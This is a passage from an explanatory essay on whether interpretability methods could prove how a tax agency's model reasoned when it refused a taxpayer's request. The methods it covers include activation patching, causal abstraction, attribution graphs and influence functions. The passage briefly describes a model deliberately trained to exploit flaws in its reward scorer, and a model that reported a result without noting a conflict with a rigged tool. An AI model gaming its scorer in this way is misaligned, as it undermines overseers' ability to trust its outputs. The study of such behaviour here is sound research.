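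Some of the descriptions have passed independent checks. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and used the difference between them to steer the model. It switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

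Most of the specific claims in such descriptions are nevertheless unreliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues checked four publicly released autoencoders in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of their claims. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and then other invented names. The descriptions evidently still carry real information, because a separate model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

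These checks compare the descriptions with the text, so the engineers could not use them to verify a phrase like "illness too short to excuse delay" in a description of Reid's letter, because the letter does not discuss the model's conclusion. A second tool might not help much either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle and an autoencoder applied to the same activation shared only a minority of concepts. The ATO's engineers could reasonably use such a phrase to decide what to test next, but a court should not treat it as a record of the model's reasoning.

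### How a feature gets its name

The labels on the agency's list have a similar weakness, since a person or another language model inferred them from the texts on which each feature was most active. Researchers usually test a label by asking a further model to predict from it which new texts will activate the feature, then counting how often the model is right. For features with a clear meaning, they can use an independent measure instead. Bricken and colleagues tested a feature that responds to Arabic script this way and found that its strong activations were almost all on Arabic text, but its weak ones were less dependable.

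A label can pass such a test and still be wrong about the case in dispute. Suppose the engineers test "no hardship shown" on 1,000 letters:

| | Letter describes hardship | Letter describes no hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Documents attached | 540 | 60 |
| No documents attached | 40 | 360 |

Suppose also that the feature actually responds to missing documents, so it is active on the 400 letters in the bottom row and on no others. The label "no hardship shown" correctly predicts 360 active cases and 540 inactive ones, which makes it 90 per cent accurate. Its mistakes include all 40 letters that describe hardship without attaching proof, among them Reid's letter about three weeks in hospital. The engineers could expose the label's error by writing pairs of letters that differ only in their attachments or only in what they say about hardship.

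### Active, used and weighed

Even a correct label would not show that the model weighed Reid's hardship, because a hardship feature could be active for many reasons other than the decision. A model that predicts text must represent a letter's subject and tone, if only to produce a suitably sympathetic reply. Hu and colleagues draw on an example from neuroscience in which researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify it.

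A feature could also affect the refusal without the model weighing anything, for example if any mention of hospital took one point off a refusal score. An officer who considered the request properly would give three weeks in hospital far more weight if the payment were one month late than if it were five months late. To establish that the model did the same, the engineers would need to show that the effect of the hospital stay depends on the length of the delay.

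A probe that beats well-chosen controls can support one of the five claims the ATO might make, that the network represented a relevant fact. The probe alone cannot show that the fact influenced the output, but an edit like the one in the Othello experiments can show both. A probe that finds "129 days unexplained" in the activations would point towards the next claim, that the model computed an intermediate conclusion and used it. The engineers would still have to rule out that the probe did the subtraction, and then change the 129 in the activations to see whether the model still refuses.

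## Evidence from changing the network's internal steps

The most direct way to test whether the network computed and used an intermediate conclusion, such as "129 days unexplained", is to change that conclusion in the activations for Dana Reid's letter.

### Swapping activations between two letters

Engineers rarely know how a network encodes a number, so they cannot just type in a new one. Activation patching avoids this problem by copying activations from another run. The engineers would write a second letter that matches Reid's except that the taxpayer spent 140 of the 150 days in hospital. Suppose the model outputs "cancel" for this letter. The engineers save its activations, run Reid's letter again and overwrite the activations at one chosen place in the network with the saved ones. The later layers then continue from the replaced activations. If the output changes from "refuse" to "cancel",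 that place must carry some difference between the two letters that affects the output. Researchers do this routinely, and Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, an open-source library for saving, removing and replacing activations during a run.

The engineers could repeat the swap at every layer and every word to trace where the difference travels, but they would not learn what it is. The chosen place might carry the number of days in hospital, the number of days left unexplained, or just the verdict "cancel". If they overwrite enough of the network at once, the output is bound to change, because this in effect replaces Reid's letter with the other one. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that patching results vary with how researchers alter the comparison text and measure the effect.

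### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction uses patching to test a specific hypothesis. The engineers first write down an algorithm the network might be using. For Reid's case, it could subtract the days in hospital from the days of delay and refuse if more than 60 days remain. They then pick the part of the network they think holds the result of the subtraction, change that result in both the algorithm and the network, and compare the outputs. In the algorithm, replacing Reid's 129 with the other taxpayer's 10 changes "refuse" to "cancel". If the network does the same subtraction, copying the matching activations from the other taxpayer's case into Reid's should have the same effect.

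Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out an algorithm. A network *L* matches an algorithm *H* if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change *i* that the investigators allow. Here *L* with the subscript *i* is the network after the change, ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's terms.

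Geiger and colleagues' main example is a puzzle from animal psychology, which chimpanzees can solve and pigeons so far cannot. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm checks each pair in turn and compares the results. In a small illustrative network, two neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) for the first pair. Both are zero if the objects are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The result "the first pair is the same" therefore corresponds to both neurons being zero. When the first pair is the same, overwriting both neurons with their values from a run where it was different should reverse the network's answer, whatever the second pair is.

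An algorithm's steps are harder to locate in trained networks. When researchers trained a network on this puzzle, they could not match the steps to any groups of neurons, but they did find a match after rotating the axes, which means treating fixed mixtures of neurons as the parts. Researchers usually search for such mixtures by computer. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the standard method, distributed alignment search, which gradually adjusts the mixtures until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

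The usual score for a match is interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers take many pairs of inputs, copy the chosen part from one run into the other, and count how often the network's output is the one the algorithm gives after the same swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the outputs agree after the swap}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

The score depends on the choice of pairs. Suppose the engineers test 100 pairs of letters, and in 70 of them the algorithm predicts "refuse" both before and after the swap. A swap that does nothing would then score 70 per cent, so the informative pairs are the 30 in which the output should change.

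A high score also doesn't show where the network represents each step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all the corresponding changes without anyone knowing which part of the network belongs to which step, and that establishing this requires a separate mapping from parts to steps. The ATO would need such a mapping because it has to identify a particular conclusion about Reid's illness.

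### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In the best-known result of this kind, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The prompt does not mention Texas, so if the model used "Texas" to reach its answer, it had to supply that step itself.

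The researchers found groups of features that they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and suppressed them one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unaffected. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's answer was no longer a capital. The network evidently processed the two parts of the question separately before combining them.

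For the swap, the researchers ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then reran the Dallas sentence, suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar swaps worked for places that are not American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

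This is the best evidence so far that a language model computed an intermediate conclusion and used it. Suppressing "Texas" could have shown only that the answer depended on those features. Replacing "Texas" with "California" produced "Sacramento", the answer someone would give if they knew the state capitals but thought Dallas was in California. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for part of a system to represent something: the part carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent it. The Dallas experiment gives evidence of all three. The edited Othello boards gave similar evidence, but that network only played Othello, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku is a general language model of the kind an agency might use on letters.

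The result does not establish the fourth claim, that the network made an inference that holds across cases. The network could have looked up the state and then the capital, like the two-table version of Block's machine.

Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass "Texas". The swap showed that the route through "Texas" could determine the answer, but not how much it had contributed in the original run. In another of their experiments, removing even a weak contribution changed the answer. They studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the scoring flaws contributed only weakly to this answer, and less than ordinary recipe features did,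 but suppressing that contribution changed the answer to "vegetables".

If the ATO's engineers replaced the model's internal conclusion that "illness does not explain the delay" with its opposite, and the model then cancelled Reid's interest, they would know that the model can use such a conclusion. But her actual letter might still have resulted mostly from a direct route from "late payment" to "refuse".

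### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found a different kind of intermediate step in poetry. They gave the model a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that produces one word at a time could instead have written the line without a plan and chosen a rhyme only at the end.

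The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead, trying each position in the text in turn. The swap affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. The early choice of last word also shaped the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording before the last word changed from "like" to something that suited "habit". When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

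The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some of the plans.

Unlike the Dallas experiment, which concerns a fact the model supplied about its input, the rhyme experiment concerns a result the model selected before writing the words that led to it. If the ATO's model wrote Reid a letter with reasons, the engineers could use the same method to check whether "refuse" was already active before the first reason, and whether replacing it with "cancel" at that point changed the reasons that followed.

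### How researchers build an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues found these features with attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another as the model produces a single output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce each block's output rather than rebuild a set of activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

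The substitute's predictions often differ from the original model's. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the researchers replaced all the blocks of neurons with their best transcoder and compared the result with the original on varied prompts, leaving out the easiest predictions. The most likely next token was the same only half the time.

For each graph they therefore correct the substitute to fit one particular prompt. They add an "error node" for everything the transcoder got wrong, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may get there by different steps. With these parts fixed, the influence of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is a simple product:

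$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the weight of the connection. If "Texas" is active at strength 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The contributions from all sources add up to the total input to "say Austin". Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. A researcher then groups related features by hand, such as the several features that make up "Texas".

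The graph leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph mostly traced the answer back to the letter "B" in the question and omitted how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In Reid's case, if the model compares three weeks with five months through attention, the graph might lead straight from "three weeks" to "refuse" and skip the comparison.

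Error nodes can hide what caused an output. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though an output can depend on a feature staying off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it answers when something else suppresses them.

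A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by changing that model's activations. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Their predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for those many layers later, because errors accumulate. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects. They gave most weight to changes in the words the model produced, because their method guarantees some of the agreement among internal features.

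Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, which prove that a mechanism can exist. If the ATO's engineers built a graph for Reid's letter and found no conclusion about her illness, that would be weak evidence that the model had not reached one. A successful graph for the Dallas sentence is equally weak evidence about what the model does with a letter.

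### Many explanations for one network

Even when an explanation passes every test, a different one may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on, then whether only the second is on. Both methods reach the same answers through different intermediate steps.

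The researchers found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network, that could compute XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

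As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

These are toy networks, and large language models may be different because they must use the same parts for a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept this but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show that it does. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

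They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. That may satisfy an engineer, but it is less useful to the ATO, which has to prove how the model arrived at one particular refusal.

A court would not need a unique explanation of the whole network, though. Suppose ten explanations of the decision to refuse Reid survive testing, and all ten include the conclusion that her illness does not explain the delay. Differences between them over which neurons represented that conclusion would not matter. But if one of the ten instead went straight from "late payment" to "refuse", the agency would not have proved its case.

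### Mappings that do the reasoning themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if there are no limits on the mapping between a network and an algorithm, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.

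These two assumptions explain most of the result. If every letter leaves a unique trace, a powerful enough mapping can identify the letter from its trace, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and write in activations that produce it. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the mapping did the computation. A powerful probe can mislead in the same way by doing Reid's subtraction itself.

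The researchers also tried this on real networks. One task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm has an intermediate step that checks the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, untrained language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, although they could not complete the sentence.

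One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. On the names task, rotations fitted the network well only after it had trained enough to do the task, as one would hope. But networks may not store everything so simply. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a step of an algorithm non-linearly, though researchers had found such storage in small networks. The ATO's engineers could therefore miss a real conclusion by allowing only simple mappings, or create a false one by allowing complicated mappings.

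Testing a mapping on new cases helps more. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible mapping had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. Their proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but does not show that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. Engineers who trained a mapping on letters about hospital stays could test it on letters about floods or bereavements. The algorithm's prediction would be the same, since a taxpayer who lost 21 of 150 days to a flood also has 129 days left to explain.

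### Swaps that create their own effects

Simple mappings can also mislead, because a swap can open a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose one activation is 3 if a letter mentions a hospital and −3 if it doesn't, and no later layer uses it. The model outputs "cancel" if a second activation is positive and "refuse" if it is negative. This second activation is −1 both for Reid's letter and for a letter from someone who was never ill, so the model refuses both.

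An engineer now treats the sum of the two activations as one feature and their difference as another. The sum is 2 for Reid and −4 for the other taxpayer. The engineer copies Reid's sum into the other letter and leaves that letter's difference at −2:

| | First activation | Second activation | Sum | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid's letter | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | refuse |
| Other letter | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | refuse |
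| Other letter after the swap | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | cancel |

In normal operation the model ignores the hospital, although the swap seems to show that mentioning a hospital leads the model to cancel the interest.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such effects in real language models in *Parasite Features*. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, they looked for a feature that would make the verb plural if the subject was a woman, as in "the woman are". No competent model follows this rule, but they found a mapping, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb.

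In their second case, they looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the "carry the one" step in adding two-digit numbers. This case is more worrying, because researchers might well expect to find such a feature. Swaps changed the answers much as the algorithm predicted. But removing the two dimensions that the mapping had identified lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model evidently depended little on them.

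Makelov and colleagues had already raised a narrower version of this problem, arguing that some successful swaps work through dormant pathways and so misrepresent the network. Wu and colleagues replied that moving activations in directions that later layers ignore does not by itself make a swap unfaithful. *Parasite Features* avoids part of this dispute because its examples do not depend on dormant pathways. Each example combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with a direction that controls the output, and both can be active in normal use.

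This objection applies less to the Dallas experiment than to most others, because nobody trained a mapping to make the swap succeed. The transcoder's features were learned without using the two-step hypothesis, and the "California" features came from an ordinary run on a sentence about Oakland. Suppressing "Dallas" also weakened "Texas", which is evidence about how the model normally operates. But Sutter and colleagues suspect that methods such as sparse autoencoders could also merge two unrelated directions into one feature. Some of Anthropic's interventions were also unnaturally strong. To make the model give a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength.

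Removing a part is a useful check on a swap, which can create a false effect, but removal can also hide a real one. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove an attention head, later parts of a language model sometimes compensate. A small effect from removal therefore does not prove that the model never used the part. They compare this with research on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their singing. If a swap changes Reid's refusal but removing the same part does not, the engineers would have to find out whether the swap created a false effect or the model compensated for the removal.

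### Testing rival explanations of Reid's refusal

The engineers can guard against many of these errors by comparing rival explanations that predict different results. Suppose they find a part of the network that affects the refusal. It might hold the number of days that Reid's illness leaves unexplained, the number of days she spent in hospital, or just the verdict. They could copy this part into the run on her letter from letters by other taxpayers:

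| Copied from | If it holds unexplained days | If it holds hospital days | If it holds the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days late, 140 in hospital | cancel | cancel | cancel |
| 40 days late, 5 in hospital | cancel | refuse | cancel |
| The same letter, with the model asked how many days are unexplained | 35 | 145 | 129 |

The first swap cannot distinguish between the three explanations, although it is the obvious one to try. The second can rule out hospital days, because 5 days in hospital would leave 145 of Reid's 150 days unexplained. The third changes the question, so the same intermediate conclusion should lead to a different kind of answer. An answer of "35" would be strong evidence that the part holds a result the model can use for more than one purpose. Lindsey and colleagues made a similar distinction between "Texas" and "say Austin".

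To be fair to Reid, the engineers should choose which part of the network to change and write down their predictions before they work with her letter. They should also test their method on letters worded differently from the ones they used to develop it. Otherwise they could try hundreds of places in the network and report the one that happened to fit.

Reid's case would be harder than the table suggests. "Texas" has an obvious counterpart, "California", which another sentence reliably activates. But an officer considering whether it would be fair and reasonable to cancel interest may weigh the illness, the lost income and the taxpayer's record together. The engineers couldn't simply subtract one of these from another, so they would first have to decide what the alternative conclusion was and which letter should produce it.

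### Proposed standards

In a November 2026 position paper, Hu and colleagues set out six principles for drawing conclusions from experiments like these. Two are to separate information that a network represents from information it uses, and to separate a part's importance from its function. Both apply to much of the evidence already described. The other four are to consider how far a result depends on the method of measurement, treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis, work out how the parts fit together, and look for what stays the same across conditions.

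It would help the engineers to treat their choice of what to study as a hypothesis when they examine "no hardship shown". Their tool produces features, but that does not mean the model stores its assessment of Reid's hardship in one feature. They could remove that feature and check whether the other activations still contain the information. They could also test whether a smaller part accounts for the same effect.

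Hu and colleagues use an experiment on mice to illustrate the question of how parts fit together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain are active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. A language model might behave similarly if it could refuse Reid through either a conclusion about her illness or a shortcut, so the engineers would need to suppress the two routes together as well as separately.

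Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations can fit the same network behavior. Looking for what stays the same across models and analyses may help with this problem. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although different components carried it out. If the engineers reached the same conclusion about unexplained days in several versions of the ATO's model, or with several separately trained transcoders, that conclusion would be less likely to be an accident of one analysis.

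Much of the evidence comes from models that are small or a few years old. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and even *Parasite Features*, from November 2026, uses Pythia-1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some work covers newer models. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph in their rigged-calculator test of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, but one case does not show how often such graphs succeed on models of that size.

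The principles are also only a proposal, and they include no passing threshold, such as a minimum interchange intervention accuracy. An expert witness for the ATO could follow all of them and report that the network agreed with the subtraction algorithm on 85 per cent of new letters. Reid's lawyer would then question whether the network had agreed with the algorithm on her letter.

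## Evidence that separates inference from recall and shortcuts

To tell whether the network subtracts, the engineers need to test it on letters other than Dana Reid's. A general method, a memorised answer or a few narrow rules could each lead from her letter to "illness does not explain the delay", and from there to "refuse". Even a perfect match between the network and the subtraction algorithm on her letter would therefore not show which of these the network uses.

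The subtraction algorithm, with its limit of 60 unexplained days, can be compared with a set of three narrow rules. The first refuses anyone who spent less than a month in hospital, the second cancels the interest of anyone who spent more than three months there, and the third refuses the rest if they paid more than four months late.

| Days late | Days in hospital | Subtraction | Narrow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
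| 150 (Reid) | 21 | refuse | refuse |
| 70 | 20 | cancel | refuse |
| 200 | 110 | refuse | cancel |

Both give the same result for Reid, but the narrow rule that decides her case does not depend on how late she paid. A network that had memorised answers would perform well on letters similar to its training data and unpredictably on others. To support its claim that the network made an inference that holds across cases, the ATO therefore needs tests with many letters, including unusual ones. Researchers have taken such tests furthest in arithmetic, where a computer can generate thousands of questions and their answers.

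### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes small networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The networks trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They soon got the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. A network can't have memorised the answers to pairs missing from its training data, so it must have learned a method.

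The researchers worked out the method from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It combines their sines and cosines using an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers, and *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single value of *k* would leave near-ties. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but with *k* = 35 it scores −0.99. The network the researchers studied most closely adds up the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer scores highly on all five. Removing any of the five made the network's predictions much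 worse, while removing everything else improved them.

Earlier in training, the same network had relied on memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues showed this by removing the five frequencies from its output and measuring its error on the training pairs. At first, the removal increased the error only slightly, because the memorised answers did not depend on those frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, the removal increased the error more and more as the network came to rely on the circle method. Its accuracy on the training pairs stayed close to perfect throughout, so checking only its answers to those pairs would not have revealed the change.

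Modular addition may be unusually simple in this respect. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two kinds of circuit matter for the task, one that memorises and one that generalises. A general method can still be hard to recognise. Earlier analyses of networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number found only a dense mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this mixture came from using mathematical tools suited to addition. Analysis with the right tools showed that the network converts multiplication into addition using logarithms. If the ATO's engineers looked for a general method in their model and found none, they might have been using the wrong tools.

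Even after a positive result, the engineers would have to repeat their tests whenever the ATO retrained its model. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods are messier. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, chiefly Llama 3 8B. It found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for a model to answer simple arithmetic questions, and that 91 per cent of these neurons followed a recognisable rule. When the model computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in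 that range more likely. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to particular patterns of digits. Each neuron adds a little to the score for 158, and together they make it the output.

The researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation.

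The researchers acknowledge that this conclusion depends partly on their own list of rules. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60 per cent. The models also treat a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit as people do.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons whether a sum appears in symbols, in a word problem or in computer code. This overlap is evidence that the models add the same way in all three formats. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. This result is weaker evidence, because the copied activations come from layers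 where the answer is already readable, so the copying may simply have supplied the answer.

### Rough size and last digit

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examines how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model outputs 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

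The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a table, but the model also uses it in text that isn't written as arithmetic. It was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where an observation had begun at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and when the model predicted the year of a journal volume. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which again adds numbers ending in 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

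### Whether any of this is reasoning

No part of these mechanisms obviously amounts to taking one thing to support another, as Boghossian requires. The experiments also did not test for the readiness to accept correction that Broome looks for. But all three mechanisms come closer to reasoning than Block's machine does, because they produce answers that nobody stored.

The circle method is the most general, but generality does not establish reasoning, since a pocket calculator is also general. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably object to counting the method as reasoning because its rule concerns only numbers, as they object to a fixed routine about rain and wet streets. The bag of heuristics is a harder case because each neuron resembles an association between a pattern and some likely answers. Broome counts following a bad rule as reasoning, but it is doubtful that these models follow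 any single rule.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method is the most like a person's. It reaches two partial results and needs both, and it uses the same parts for other tasks. The last-digit path looks up 6 plus 9, but most adults also recall that sum from memory, and we still say they can add. A process can therefore include some lookup and still count as reasoning, provided that it combines the stored pieces into answers for new cases. Similarly, an officer at the ATO can use rules of thumb about illness and still be reasoning, as long as he also relates the illness to the delay.

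### Rules that apply to any words

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard requires a rule that works whatever its terms are about. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest match so far. It examines how Llama 3 70B picks up abstract patterns. A simple example is ABA, as in "cat, tree, cat" and "lamp, road, lamp". Someone who has noticed the pattern will complete "sky, fish" with "sky", even though neither word appeared in the earlier examples.

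The researchers identified three stages. Attention heads in the early layers convert each word into something like a variable, based on its relation to the other words, so "cat" and "lamp" both become A. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern. Heads in the later layers then retrieve the word that variable stands for in the current example.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found heads in another trained model that resemble those of the first stage. Patching activations between texts with different patterns singled out three heads, and further tests indicated that they encode a word's role rather than the word itself.

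This is good evidence that a language model can apply a rule regardless of subject matter, which some critics of neural networks had doubted. But the patterns are artificial, and completing one is much simpler than deciding what is fair and reasonable. A model reading a letter can also react to particular words, such as "hospital", and these exercises are designed to prevent that.

### Tracing answers to training documents

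Recall should also leave traces in the relation between an answer and the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for them with influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected an answer. The exact way to find out would be to retrain the model without the document, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. The estimate is:

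$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *L* is its error on document *x*, and *f* is the log-probability of the answer. *H* is the curvature of the training error with respect to the weights. The formula estimates how training on the document shifted the weights and how much that shift raised or lowered the probability of the answer.

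The researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models made by Cohere. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical problems. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero.

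The influential documents for the mathematical problems often showed how to solve that type of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code that calculates slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure from it.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have recalled answers from rare documents outside the sample of training data they examined. They think this is unlikely, partly because documents in the sample contained steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems but had little influence. They also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and they accept that models sometimes retrieve answers.

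The ATO could apply the same method to Reid's refusal. If the most influential documents were refusals of plasterers who had been in hospital, recall would be a serious possibility. If they were guidance on how to judge the cause of a delay, that would suggest the model had learned a procedure. If the ATO had trained the model on its own past decisions, the engineers would have to include that later stage of training in the analysis, because it would matter most.

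### The Illusion of Thinking

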